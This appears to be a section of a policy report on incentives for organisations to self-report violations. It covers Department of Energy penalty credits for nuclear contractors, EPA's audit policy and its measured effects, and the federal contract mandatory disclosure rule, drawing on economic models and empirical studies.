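The department's base penalty for the most serious violations is $262,000. In the simplest case, disclosure itself costs nothing and concealment brings only the ordinary fine. With no credit, the contractor reports only if it is certain that the department will find out. With a 50 percent credit, it reports if the chance of discovery is at least 50 percent. With full credit, it reports if there is any chance of discovery.

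That last result no longer holds once disclosure has a cost. The table shows the lowest detection probability at which reporting pays. The last two columns assume that the department charges ten days of penalties, or $2.62 million, for a violation that managers knew about and concealed.

| Cost of disclosure | Half credit, one-day fine | Full credit, one-day fine | Half credit, ten-day fine | Full credit, ten-day fine |
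|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $0 | 50% | Any | 5% | Any |
| $100,000 | 64% | 28% | 8% | 4% |
| $262,000 | 75% | 50% | 14% | 9% |
| $1,000,000 | 90% | 79% | 31% | 28% |

When disclosure costs the contractor $1 million, raising the credit from half to full barely changes its decision, because the fine is the smaller part of what it stands to lose. Fee cuts can easily be large enough to have this effect. If reporting cost a contractor as much as the $402,570 fee cut at Paducah, it would report only if it expected at least a 61 percent chance of detection, even with the whole fine cancelled.

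The ten-day penalty lowers the threshold for reporting much more, because it raises the cost of silence but not the cost of reporting. With full credit and a $100,000 cost of disclosure, the detection probability at which reporting pays falls from 28 percent to 4 percent. But the department decides case by case whether to charge extra days, and in Idaho it charged none. A contractor that saw a one in four chance of a ten-day penalty, and otherwise expected a one-day fine, would report once the detection probability reached about 11 percent. The department would get more reports, without a higher legal maximum, if contractors could count on the longer penalty.

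Full credit is also larger than Kaplow and Shavell's rule implies. If disclosure costs nothing and concealed violations draw the ordinary fine when caught, their rule implies a credit of 1 − p, which is 60 percent if the department would catch 40 percent of violations. A larger credit makes a violation cheaper than it was before the offer, so contractors have less reason to prevent violations. The department offsets this by reserving half of the reduction for contractors that correct the fault thoroughly, which can be expensive.

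### Why a firm may prefer not to look

The reporting condition applies to a contractor that already knows about a violation. Many violations are found only if someone searches for them, and the search can create evidence.

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes a case from the 1990s in which the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado, carried out a costly environmental review and discovered that beer spilled during brewing was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed the results, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. The state would never have known about the emissions without the review.

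Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, explain the problem with an example. If a firm does not monitor its staff, five employees break the law and the government has a one-in-five chance of detecting each violation, so the firm can expect to pay one fine. If the firm does monitor, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two because monitoring leaves records that the government can obtain. The firm can then expect to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. Monitoring prevents two violations but leaves the firm worse off. A larger fine does not help, because it raises the expected fines with and without monitoring by the same proportion.

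The same thing can happen to a contractor that would receive full credit for reporting. Suppose it has a hidden violation with a $262,000 fine and a $100,000 cost of disclosure. The department would find the violation with a probability of 20 percent if the contractor never looked, and 50 percent if it looked and left a paper trail. The contractor's expected costs are:

- $72,400 if it does not look
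- $100,000 if it looks and reports
- $181,000 if it looks and stays silent

Once the contractor has found the violation, it will report it, but it would rather not have found it, even if the search were free. A ten-day penalty for concealment would raise the cost of looking and staying silent to $1.36 million. It would not change the cost of looking and reporting or the cost of not looking, so it would not encourage the contractor to look. The department can also charge extra days when a contractor should have known about a violation, but a contractor with no particular warning has little reason to fear that.

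In this example, searching for violations breaks even only if the cost of disclosure falls to $65,500 or the fine for a violation that the contractor never looked for rises to $400,000, which is more than the legal maximum for one day. The example leaves out other reasons to search, such as preventing an accident. Those reasons are often strong, but the indemnity weakens them.

### Separate credit for looking and telling

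To encourage reporting, a credit must leave a contractor that reports a violation better off than one that knows of it and stays silent. To encourage monitoring as well, it must leave that contractor better off than one that never knew, which is usually in a better position than the one that stays silent. This can require a larger fine, as in Arlen and Kraakman's example, where each violation does $100,000 of harm. They would charge a firm that monitors and reports $200,000 for each violation, so that with a one in two chance of detection it bears the full harm on average. If the government has an 80 percent chance of finding a violation that the firm already knows about, a $250,000 fine for silence is enough to make the firm report it. To make monitoring pay, the fine for a firm that doesn't monitor must be at least $300,000 plus the cost of the monitoring.

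Under Arlen and Kraakman's scheme, even a firm that does everything right pays $200,000. They want the firm to bear the cost of the harm its business causes, because otherwise it would spend too little on prevention. The department's full credit eliminates the fine, which encourages reporting more but removes some of the pressure to spend on prevention.

They also prefer to reward monitoring and reporting separately where courts may make mistakes or a firm cannot fully control its staff. If a firm is rewarded only for doing both and doubts that its employees will pass on what they find, it may stop monitoring too. Under separate rewards, a firm that monitored well but honestly missed a violation still gets credit for monitoring. But a firm could also find a violation and pretend it hadn't, so someone has to be able to check what it knew.

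The department gives a single credit for finding and reporting violations, and generally bases it on results, so a contractor that inspects diligently can still lose it after an accident. This means the department mostly doesn't have to judge how good the inspections were. But a contractor deciding how much to spend on inspections must allow for the chance that it will lose the credit anyway.

Another way to encourage firms to look for violations is to bar the authority from using a firm's own audit against it. At least 18 US states had some form of this privilege for environmental audits by the end of 1996. Arlen and Kraakman object that the privilege usually shields guilty employees from the evidence too, which gives those employees less to fear.

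### How to reward a search nobody saw

Pfaff and Sanchirico would impose a higher fine on firms that have not investigated. But an authority rarely knows how hard a firm looked, so they suggest three signs it could use instead.

The authority can base the fine partly on how it found the violation. In the article's example, it catches 30 percent of the firms that investigated themselves and 15 percent of those that did not. It finds an incriminating internal document in 70 percent of the cases against firms that investigated, but in only 20 percent of the others. Such a document is a sign that the firm had been looking for violations, so the authority can charge much less when it finds one. If the fine is one and a third times the harm with a document and eight times the harm without one, both kinds of firm face an expected fine equal to the harm. (The article prints the lower fine as one-third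 of the harm, but the calculation works only with one and a third.) A firm then loses nothing by keeping honest records. The idea would be hard to defend in public, though, because a firm with a damning memo would pay a sixth of what a firm without one paid.

The department uses the second sign, disclosure. A firm that has not looked for violations has none to disclose, so a discount for disclosure in effect rewards looking. This works only if the reports are honest. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a firm might disclose its smaller violations so that it is inspected less and its serious ones are not found.

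Pfaff and Sanchirico's last proposal is an extra fine for a violation that the firm would have fixed if it had known about it. A missing guard on a machine is cheap to replace, so if the authority finds one missing, the firm probably never checked. The extra fine punishes the firm for its ignorance, and the authority does not have to prove what managers knew. The department also takes into account whether a contractor missed earlier opportunities to find a fault, but it does so mainly to withhold credit, while Pfaff and Sanchirico would add to the fine.

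### A laboratory test

Murphy and Stranlund tested some of these predictions on 180 students at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst. Each student ran an imaginary business and chose its probability of an accident, from 5 to 95 percent. A safer choice earned less money. The computer had a 60 percent chance of auditing each student and charged $2.50 for any accident it found, so the expected fine for an accident was $1.50.

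In six further rounds, the students could commit to reporting any accident in exchange for a lower fine. In three of these rounds they learned for free whether they had had an accident. In the other three they had to pay 20 cents to find out, and could not report unless they paid. Each student played all seven versions for real money, in varying order after the first. The table gives the totals the researchers estimated from the students' choices.

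| Fine for a reported accident | Students who chose to report | Accidents | Audits | Fines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No reporting allowed | – | 92 | 108 | 55 |
| $2.35, free to find out | 38 | 83 | 96 | 58 |
| $1.50, free to find out | 79 | 91 | 82 | 72 |
| $0.97, free to find out | 117 | 112 | 61 | 98 |
| $1.50, 20 cents to find out | 66 | 86 | 86 | 67 |
| $0.97, 20 cents to find out | 94 | 99 | 73 | 83 |
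| $0.60, 20 cents to find out | 134 | 119 | 51 | 109 |

The $1.50 fine with free information follows Kaplow and Shavell's rule, and it worked much as they predicted. Accidents stayed level while audits fell by about a quarter. Lower fines brought in more reports, but the students took less care. With a 60-cent fine, accidents were about 30 percent higher than when nobody could report. Unlike a nuclear contractor with full credit, the students always paid a fine when they reported, but they didn't have to pay to correct the fault.

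At the same fine of 97 cents, charging students 20 cents for information also cut the number who chose to report from 117 to 94. To make up for the charge, the authority had to offer a lower fine, and accidents rose. This supports the view that people need a stronger incentive to look for violations than to report them.

Many students did not choose the option that cost less on average. At $2.35, 38 of them reported although silence would have cost less, and at 97 cents with free information, 63 stayed silent although reporting would have cost less. Some may have disliked risk and others enjoyed it, but the researchers did not measure this. A credit set exactly at the break-even point will therefore fail to persuade many people, and in this case it persuaded fewer than half.

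The students had an easier decision than a contractor has. They knew the chance of an audit, which was high and did not rise if they paid to find out about an accident. So the experiment did not test the problem that Coors faced, where looking for violations produces evidence of them. Each student also decided alone and kept the money.

### Unknown odds, managers and a single customer

No contractor knows its chance of being caught the way the students did. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some violators stay silent because they underestimate that chance, and others because they know from their circumstances that they are unlikely to be caught. The second group is more worrying, because if the credit is the same for every violation, contractors will report the ones that the department would probably have found anyway and keep quiet about the rest. If concealment brought only the ordinary fine,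 a false log entry with a 10 percent chance of detection would need a 90 percent credit, even if the contractor lost nothing else by disclosing it.

Kaplow and Shavell would give larger reductions for violations that are harder to detect, and smaller ones to people who confess after the police have gathered evidence. The department's rules on accidents and on reports made under pressure follow the second part of this advice, but no rule gives extra credit for reporting a fault that nobody else would have found.

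The calculation also treats the contractor as one person. Arlen and Kraakman note that managers of a publicly held company bear much of the burden of policing it but do not directly pay its fines. A manager may lose a bonus or a job by reporting, and may have retired or moved to another company before anyone finds the violation. The reactor manager in Idaho would have had to admit that his operators had signed false records, and a discount on Lockheed Martin's fine gave him little reason to do so. Arlen and Kraakman think a better fine for the company cannot solve this, and suggest incentives aimed at individuals, such as rewards for employees who report violations or penalties for supervisors.

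A credit for the company can still help indirectly. Once an employee has broken a rule, an ordinary fine gives the company a strong incentive to hide the violation, and the employee knows this. If reporting would save the company money, its threat to report employees becomes believable.

Finally, the theory mostly treats each violation as a one-off, while a nuclear contractor may deal with the same customer for decades. Much of the harm it risks by disclosing a violation comes later, through closer inspections, lower fees or a lost renewal. The long relationship also lets the customer reward candour in ways a court could not, as the Oak Ridge field office did when it promised to look favourably on active reporting. Kaplow and Shavell point out that private parties can also reduce penalties for self-reporting, for example when an employer is more lenient with workers who admit to drug use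 or theft than with those it catches.

Stafford, in *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, modelled an authority that goes easier in future on firms that police themselves. In the model, firms audited more, disclosed more of their accidental violations and cleaned up more. But under reasonable assumptions, some firms also self-policed instead of complying with rules that can only be broken deliberately. A customer that relaxes its inspections in return for reports could therefore get more reports but also more deliberate violations. It would also lower the chance of detecting violations, which gives firms their reason to report.

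## The Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy and its measured effects

Researchers can use pollution-control data to check Stafford's warning that firms might disclose violations to get fewer inspections. Since 1995, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces federal environmental law, has reduced fines for firms that report their own violations. Thousands of facilities have used this audit policy, enough for researchers to compare those that disclosed violations with those that did not.

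EPA adopted the policy under pressure. After cases like that of the Coors brewery, many states adopted the audit privilege that Arlen and Kraakman criticise. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) lists 25 states that had the privilege by August 2001, and 21 that gave some immunity from penalties to firms that reported and corrected violations. EPA called such laws "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take back regulatory powers from states that passed them, while offering firms a conditional discount on penalties instead.

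### The discount and its conditions

An environmental fine generally has two parts. The punitive part depends on the gravity of the violation, and the other part takes back the money the firm saved by violating. A firm that skipped required tests for several months, for example, would owe what the tests would have cost. Under EPA's current audit policy, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), a firm that meets nine conditions pays none of the punitive part, but EPA can still collect the savings.

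EPA states the conditions as follows:

1. The firm found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
2. The law did not already require the monitoring, sampling or audit that revealed it.
3. The firm told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if the law requires.
4. It did so before a regulator would probably have learned of the violation from an investigation or a tip.
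5. It corrected the violation and repaired any harm, in most cases within 60 days of discovery.
6. It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at the facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the firm's facilities in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or a consent agreement.
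9. The firm cooperated.

A firm that meets every condition except the first still gets 75 percent off the punitive part of the penalty. The remaining 25 percent is a small, separate reward for looking for violations, close to what Arlen and Kraakman recommended. EPA also promises not to recommend prosecution of a firm that discloses a crime in good faith and meets the applicable conditions. It does not routinely ask for audit reports.

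The 2000 revision lengthened the reporting deadline from 10 days to 21, about the same as the 20 days a nuclear contractor has. But EPA's period starts when any employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, while a nuclear contractor's starts when the contractor itself decides that it has a noncompliance. Under EPA's rule, the period for Triad at Los Alamos would probably have started on 14 May 2024, 192 days before Triad reported the problem with its plutonium capsules.

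### The electronic portal

Since December 2015, firms have had to disclose most civil violations through the eDisclosure website, which EPA (2015) expected to save time for both firms and the agency. The law firm Peckar & Abramson's *EPA's New eDisclosure Portal* explains that the website sorts disclosures into two categories. Category 1 covers many violations of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires firms to tell the authorities what hazardous chemicals they hold. The system processes these disclosures automatically, and EPA spot-checks them. Category 2 covers violations of all other laws, along with right-to-know violations that the firm did not find systematically or that EPA excludes from Category 1. The firm gets an automatic acknowledgement of a Category 2 disclosure, and EPA decides whether the firm qualifies for the discount only if the agency later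 considers enforcement.

A firm that failed to file a form can settle quickly, but one that discloses an illegal emission may never learn whether it qualified for the reduced penalty. EPA said it would screen Category 2 disclosures for crimes and imminent hazards. National Law Review's *EPA Audit Policy Update* reports that EPA's Inspector General examined disclosures from June 2021 to May 2022 and found that the agency lacked the controls to ensure this screening took place.

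EPA still offered the discount on the same nine conditions in June 2026, according to its website. National Law Review, citing EPA figures, reports that more than 10,000 organisations had used the policy at nearly 28,000 facilities by about 2021.

### Who discloses

Most of the evidence suggests that firms disclose more violations when regulators are watching them. *Turning Themselves In*, an early version of work that Jodi Short and Michael Toffel published in 2008, found that a facility was more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected it, taken enforcement action against it or singled it out for closer scrutiny.

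*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) found a similar pattern among about 631,000 hazardous waste facilities. Almost 90 percent had gone five years without an inspection, and these were less likely to disclose violations than the rest. The reporting condition predicts this, since a firm that nobody inspects risks little by not disclosing.

Stretesky, however, compared companies that had disclosed violations with a control group in *Corporate self-policing and the environment* and found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions made disclosure more likely. The effect is hard to isolate partly because large facilities attract more inspections and also have more violations to disclose. In Stafford's data, a large producer of hazardous waste was over three times as likely as a typical facility to be inspected and seven times as likely to disclose. Stafford controlled for facility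 size and still found a link between inspections and disclosure, which makes the link more credible, although facilities of the same size can differ in other ways.

In 2010, Short and Toffel also examined what makes firms keep a promise to police themselves. Inspections did more than threats to make firms keep that promise, according to *Virtue or Else* in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*.

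### What they disclose

Pfaff and Sanchirico's 2004 study compared the violations that firms disclosed from 1994 to 1999 with those in EPA's ordinary enforcement cases. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations, but only 17 percent of those in ordinary cases. In one case that EPA publicised, the telephone company GTE had not told local authorities about batteries filled with sulphuric acid at 229 sites, and EPA counted 511 violations.

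The table compares the disclosed violations with the cases EPA decided through its administrative judges. The fines for disclosed violations are those EPA proposed before applying the discount.

| Subject of the law | Share of disclosed violations | Share of administrative cases | Average fine, disclosed | Average fine, administrative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemical emergencies and right to know | 72% | 11% | $6,825 | $13,847 |
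| Hazardous waste | 9% | 13% | $468 | $20,537 |
| Toxic substances | 7% | 8% | $9,672 | $40,522 |
| Water pollution | 7% | 26% | $1,320 | $12,912 |
| Pesticides | 5% | 8% | $5,000 | $10,055 |
| Air pollution | 0.2% | 11% | $49,658 | $14,121 |

Pfaff and colleagues take the lower fines as a sign that the disclosed violations were less serious, even under the same law. Air pollution is the exception, but it had only four disclosed cases. The fines are weaker evidence than the types of violation, though, because officials may not have calculated fines they were going to cancel. Most of the disclosed hazardous waste violations were failures to notify EPA of hazardous waste activity, and the average proposed fine for these was zero. Firms that EPA caught breaking the same section paid $14,256 on average.

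A missing report can also be dangerous if firefighters arrive without knowing what is in the building. Some firms disclosed more serious violations, including illegal shipments of hazardous waste and a failure to install required air pollution equipment. Firms may now be disclosing a wider range of violations. In more recent figures in National Law Review, right-to-know violations are down to 55 percent and air pollution violations are up to 17 percent, though some of the air pollution violations could be paperwork too.

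### Why the disclosed violations were mostly paperwork

One explanation is that EPA cancels only the punitive part of the fine, so even with the full discount, the credit *c* in the reporting condition is just that part's share of the whole fine. If disclosure has no other drawbacks, it is worthwhile when the chance of being caught is greater than 1 − *c*, whatever the size of the fine.

Failing to file a form saves a firm very little money. GTE had to pay back the $52,264 it had saved, but EPA cancelled the punitive part of the fine, which was $2.38 million, or about 98 percent of the total. Disclosure was therefore financially worthwhile if GTE thought its chance of being caught was above about 2 percent. With the 75 percent discount, that threshold would have been about 27 percent. If a factory had put off buying expensive pollution equipment, the savings might make up half the fine, and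 the threshold would be 50 percent even with the full discount.

EPA could attract disclosures of more serious violations by also waiving the penalty that recovers what a firm saved by not complying. But Pfaff and colleagues point out that firms might then break the rules on purpose. A firm that knew EPA checked its smokestack every December could turn off its scrubber in January, claim to discover the fault in November and keep the money it had saved.

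Another explanation they consider is that the clean air and clean water laws already require firms to monitor and report many emissions, which leaves less to disclose voluntarily. But EPA's own cases included many emissions violations, so the required monitoring was not catching everything. They cannot use their data to test Pfaff and Sanchirico's earlier warning that firms might disclose small violations to keep regulators away from serious ones.

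### What happens after a firm discloses

EPA has never promised fewer inspections in return for disclosure, and its staff interpret disclosures differently. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a firm that had disclosed a violation. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a firm that makes one mistake is probably making others.

Both of the main studies found that regulators inspected facilities less often after they disclosed violations. Stafford estimated how disclosing a violation in 2001 affected the chance of an inspection in 2002 for the 325 hazardous waste facilities that had done so. On average, the chance fell by about four-fifths. For a typical facility with a clean record, it fell from 1.57 percent to 0.12 percent, and for one with a poor record, from 15.33 percent to 0.08 percent. If these figures are right, a firm with a poor record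 could avoid almost all risk of inspection for a year by disclosing a minor violation.

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, followed facilities under the Clean Air Act for up to five years after disclosure and found a smaller effect. From a full sample of 19,986 facilities, they matched 688 disclosers with facilities in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before disclosure. Inspections of disclosers fell by 17 percent relative to those of non-disclosers.

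The researchers also measured whether facilities that disclosed violations went on to pollute less. They counted releases of toxic chemicals from unusual events such as ruptured tanks, which regular audits ought to prevent. They chose this measure over violations because regulators find fewer violations at facilities they inspect less, which could have skewed the results. The releases fell by 20 percent, or about one fewer per facility every three years. Firms report these releases themselves, so poor reporting could explain some of the fall, but a firm that had just started auditing would probably notice more of its leaks.

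Almost all of this improvement came from facilities with clean records, where releases and inspections both fell by 23 percent. Toffel and Short found no clear change in either measure at facilities that regulators had cited in the disclosure year or the two years before.

The two studies contradict each other on facilities with poor records, which matter most. Stafford's results suggest that regulators rewarded these facilities the most, while Toffel and Short's suggest that regulators gave them no reward. The studies cover different laws and periods, which may explain some of the difference. Toffel and Short's estimate is probably safer to rely on. Stafford's depends on the assumption that state immunity laws affect whether firms disclose but not whether regulators inspect them. It also implies that inspections of troubled facilities almost stopped, which is hard to believe.

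The fall in toxic releases is also evidence against the idea that disclosures are mainly a distraction, at least for firms with clean records. In their published article, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that disclosers had improved enough to deserve the lighter inspections.

### The selection problem

Firms choose whether to disclose, and those that do may already be the careful ones. Suppose a factory hires a good environmental manager, who starts regular audits, discloses the violations they uncover and fixes the leaking tanks. The factory's releases would fall after the disclosure, but they would have fallen even without a penalty discount.

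Toffel and Short's method removes part of this problem. They compared each facility with its own past, so lasting differences between facilities could not produce the result, and they checked that disclosers and non-disclosers had been following similar trends beforehand. But neither step would rule out the effect of a new manager who arrived in the year of the disclosure.

A regulator deciding where to send its inspectors hardly needs to know why disclosers are careful. If disclosers with clean records go on to have fewer accidents, it can inspect them less. But disclosure may stop being a sign of care if firms learn that it leads to fewer inspections, because careless firms would then have a reason to disclose too. Stafford raises this concern about any attempt by EPA to advertise the lighter inspections.

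A government deciding whether to offer a discount needs to know whether it makes firms more careful. Comparing firms under the same policy cannot establish that. Guerrero and Innes come closer by comparing industries in different states from 1989 to 2003, when some states passed audit laws and others did not. Toxic pollution tended to fall where states protected audit documents or gave limited immunity, and rose where they gave sweeping immunity. This comparison also has a selection problem, because states with worsening pollution may have been more or less inclined to pass such laws.

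All these studies use data from before 2004, and none covers the electronic portal.

### Does the policy let violators off?

Opponents argue that the policy protects polluters from punishment and gives firms less reason to comply. EPA responds that a firm cannot profit from a violation if it has to pay back what it saved, and that the worst violations and repeat offenders do not qualify. Industry has complained that the policy offers firms too little, because the discount is a guideline that EPA need not follow, firms must still pay back their savings, and they cannot be sure they will avoid prosecution.

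GTE's penalty was low by Kaplow and Shavell's rule of charging the expected fine. It owed about 2 percent of its full fine, which would be right only if EPA had almost no chance of finding the batteries. But EPA learned about 229 sites it might otherwise never have checked, and local fire departments learned what was in them. That seems a reasonable trade for paperwork violations. Guerrero and Innes's results also give some support to EPA's choice of a limited discount over the broad immunity that some states adopted.

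Pfaff and colleagues raised a different objection, that the policy could do harm by tying up EPA's staff with trivial confessions. The portal largely deals with this by processing routine disclosures automatically. The Inspector General's finding is more worrying. It means a firm could disclose something dangerous and escape punishment because nobody at EPA had reviewed the disclosure properly.

### Which findings apply to nuclear contractors

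Nuclear contractors probably also prefer to disclose minor violations, because this preference comes from the choice a firm makes about each violation and does not depend on the number of firms. But one cause of the preference is weaker at nuclear sites. The Department of Energy can cancel the whole fine, and it reimburses most contractors' costs, so a contractor that skips safety work often saves the government's money rather than its own. The department could repeat Pfaff and Sanchirico's comparison using its own records of the noncompliances that contractors report and those that its inspectors find.

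The link between inspections and disclosure may also hold at the department. If so, the department should expect fewer reports as it loses oversight staff, even if its sites are no safer.

The findings on lighter inspections are much less useful. EPA regulated about 1.1 million facilities in 2002 and could never visit most of them, so it benefited from any evidence about which ones it could inspect less often. The department has a few dozen sites and keeps its own staff at them. Nearly every large contractor also files reports, so disclosure alone does not set a contractor apart, and the department has to judge what each one reports and how promptly. Toffel and Short's results do support the department's practice of considering a contractor's past record when deciding how to treat a new report, but there are too few contractors to test this statistically.

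EPA is not a customer of most of the firms it fines, so a factory that discloses a violation to EPA does not put a fee or its next contract at risk the way a nuclear contractor does. Only about one in a thousand EPA-regulated facilities disclosed a violation in 2001. A customer that offers only a reduced penalty for disclosure might not see a higher rate, because its suppliers have more to lose by disclosing. But a customer, unlike EPA, can make disclosure a term of the contract.

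## Mandatory disclosure clauses in federal contracts

Since December 2008, the US government's larger contracts have required contractors to report certain crimes and false claims connected with the contract. The requirement is in clause 52.203-13 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. If a contractor's managers knowingly fail to report them, the government can bar the contractor from future contracts. For 22 years before the requirement, the Defense Department relied on voluntary disclosure and offered leniency in return, much as the Department of Energy still does for nuclear violations.

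### What the clause requires

The current version of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2021) covers large contracts that last about four months or longer, and contractors must pass it on to their larger subcontractors. The minimum contract value was $5 million in 2008 and is now $7.5 million, according to Govology's *Complying with the FAR's Code of Ethics Requirement*.

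A contractor must disclose "credible evidence" that one of its managers, employees, agents or subcontractors has committed a federal crime involving fraud, bribery, a conflict of interest or an illegal gift. The same duty covers violations of the False Claims Act, the civil law against knowingly claiming government money that is not owed. The contractor must report in writing to the agency's inspector general and send a copy to the contracting officer, who manages the contract.

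The duty therefore covers dishonesty rather than safety. Bad welds like those at Hanford would not trigger it, but billing the government for a weld inspection that nobody carried out might. An AI lab would not have to report a dangerous capability under this clause unless fraud was involved.

The clause also requires most contractors to look for violations. They must train their staff, run a hotline and audit their own business for signs of crime. Small businesses and sellers of commercial products and services are exempt from these requirements, but they must still disclose the violations they know about. These firms may therefore be better off not looking, which is the problem Arlen and Kraakman described.

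The government's procurement councils first proposed that contractors report when they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone had broken the law. Contractors objected that this was vague and would bury the government in trivial reports. In the Federal Register's *Contractor Business Ethics Compliance Program and Disclosure Requirements* (2008), the councils explained that "credible evidence" was a higher standard that gave contractors time for a preliminary check. Commenters had suggested deadlines of 30, 60 and 90 days, but the councils did not set one. A contractor must disclose in a "timely" way, but it judges when its evidence is credible, so it has much the same control over the timing as a nuclear contractor.

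A contractor can be suspended or debarred if a principal (an owner, director, officer or senior manager) knowingly fails to disclose credible evidence of a covered violation or a significant overpayment. This holds until three years after the final payment, even if the contract does not contain the clause. A debarred firm cannot receive new federal contracts, generally for up to three years. A suspension lasts only as long as an investigation and any court case.

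A contractor whose junior staff hid a fraud from its senior managers would not risk debarment for failing to disclose it, though it could still be liable for the fraud. The Department of Energy, by contrast, treated the Idaho reactor manager's knowledge as his company's.

The rewrite of the procurement rules has so far kept the clause. In September 2025 the FAR Council, which maintains the rules, released a new version of the part that governs the clause, with "minor updates and minimal deletions", according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45*. The official text of March 2026 still had the clause under its old number. In June 2026 the council formally proposed the new version of that part, again with mainly stylistic changes. It was also considering renumbering every clause, so that the numbers start with 52.4 instead of 52.2, according to the law firm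 Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The council does not appear to have issued a final rule by September 2026.

### The credit for disclosing

A firm that violates the False Claims Act normally owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A court can lower the multiple to as little as two if the firm discloses everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation and then cooperates fully. The firm must also come forward before any case has begun and without knowing of an investigation. For an overcharge of $1 million, the damages could fall from $3 million to $2 million. The Department of Energy's policy is much more generous, because the department can waive the whole fine.

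The Justice Department can go further when it settles a case, because its guidelines give credit for disclosure, cooperation and corrective action. But the government must still recover its full loss, including interest and the cost of the investigation. The department's revised policy on companies that disclose crimes now applies to nearly all its criminal cases, according to Seyfarth's *Navigating DOJ's New Voluntary Self-Disclosure Framework in Government Contracting* (2026).

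The law firm Bradley points out that the policy rewards voluntary disclosure, which is a complication for contractors because the procurement rules already require them to disclose. Contractors raised a similar worry in 2008. The councils replied that the incentives in the procurement rules and the federal sentencing guidelines apply to both mandatory and voluntary disclosures.

### How the voluntary programme fared

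The Defense Department started its Voluntary Disclosure Program in July 1986, after a presidential commission urged defence firms to police themselves. A contractor that reported potential fraud could generally investigate the matter itself before the government checked its findings. It could expect to pay less than triple damages, and the department would put off any suspension until after the investigation. To qualify, the contractor had to cooperate, correct the problem and come forward for some reason other than fear of being caught.

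GAO's *DOD Procurement* (1996) counted 325 disclosures by September 1994, made by 138 of the more than 32,000 contractors that did business with the Defense Department. Large firms used the programme far more than small ones, and 48 of the top 100 contractors made 222 of the disclosures. The yearly number peaked at 58 in fiscal 1988 and had fallen to 25 by 1994.

The department reported recovering $290 million, but GAO objected that this included $75 million that a contractor had billed too early and later received in full. Of the 129 closed cases, 52 brought in no money. Closed cases had taken 2.8 years on average, and the open ones had already been pending for an average of 3.5 years.

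The Justice and Defense Departments, which ran the programme together, also disagreed about which firms to admit. The Justice Department thought some had disclosed only because the government was about to find out, but the Defense Department accepted them anyway. The Department of Energy avoids some of these disputes by looking mainly at whether an event has already revealed the violation, which is easier to establish than a contractor's motive.

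GAO heard several explanations for why contractors did not disclose violations. They could not predict whether the government would prosecute, and they usually had to pay for the internal investigation themselves. Some managers felt that disclosure conflicted with their duty to shareholders. Others feared that an investigation would alert employees, who could sue under the False Claims Act on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. Such whistleblower suits rose steadily after Congress increased that share in 1986, while disclosures fell. But GAO found no data to explain the fall, and only four of the closed cases involved a whistleblower suit.

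### Why the government made disclosure compulsory

By 2008 the programme was receiving fewer than ten disclosures a year, according to Miller's *The Federal Acquisition Regulation Mandatory Disclosure Rule Program* (2012). Miller was the inspector general of the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies, and had helped lead the campaign for a mandatory rule.

The Justice Department argued that contractors had largely ignored the voluntary policy for ten years. Contractors replied that the department had no evidence of unreported crimes. They said disclosures might have fallen because firms had become more honest, or because firms now took problems straight to contracting officers. No one could tell who was right from the low number of disclosures alone, just as no one can tell from a low number of reports that a nuclear site is safe. The councils argued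 more persuasively that the government kept prosecuting violations that the firms involved had not disclosed.

They also had a precedent from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. The office had found that its voluntary scheme rarely produced reports, and in 2004 it drafted a clause that made reporting compulsory. Its inspector general later said that reports had become more frequent and were coming earlier. Critics complained that the office was using the clause to investigate employees who had merely left work early. Both the inspector general and the critics had a stake in the matter, and neither gave figures.

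Congress ended the argument in June 2008 by passing a law that required contractors to report crimes and overpayments.

### Disclosures before and after

The table gives the Defense Department's figures. Government Executive's *Contractor reports of violations flowing into Defense IG's office* (2009) reported the first count under the mandatory rule, and the watchdog group POGO (2011) cited the second.

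| Period | Rule | Disclosures | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fiscal 1988, the peak year | Voluntary | 58 | 58 |
| Fiscal 1991 to 1994 | Voluntary | 117 | 29 |
| Shortly before December 2008 | Voluntary | – | Under 10 |
| December 2008 to August 2009 | Mandatory | 56 | 80 |
| October 2009 to March 2010 | Mandatory | 73 | 146 |

The rate rose at least eightfold within months, so the new rule almost certainly caused most of the increase. But the count overstates how much more the government learned, because contractors would previously have reported some of these matters only to a contracting officer, and the rule now required them to tell the inspector general as well.

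Most of the early disclosures were minor. Officials told Government Executive that the typical case involved one employee who had billed the wrong contract or spent hours a day on the internet. They had referred fewer than ten of the first 56 disclosures to investigators. Robert Burton, a former acting head of federal procurement policy, thought some firms were unsure whether they had to report and reported anyway to protect themselves. More recently, contractors have also been filing disclosures they call voluntary when the evidence may not meet the mandatory standard, according to LexBlog.

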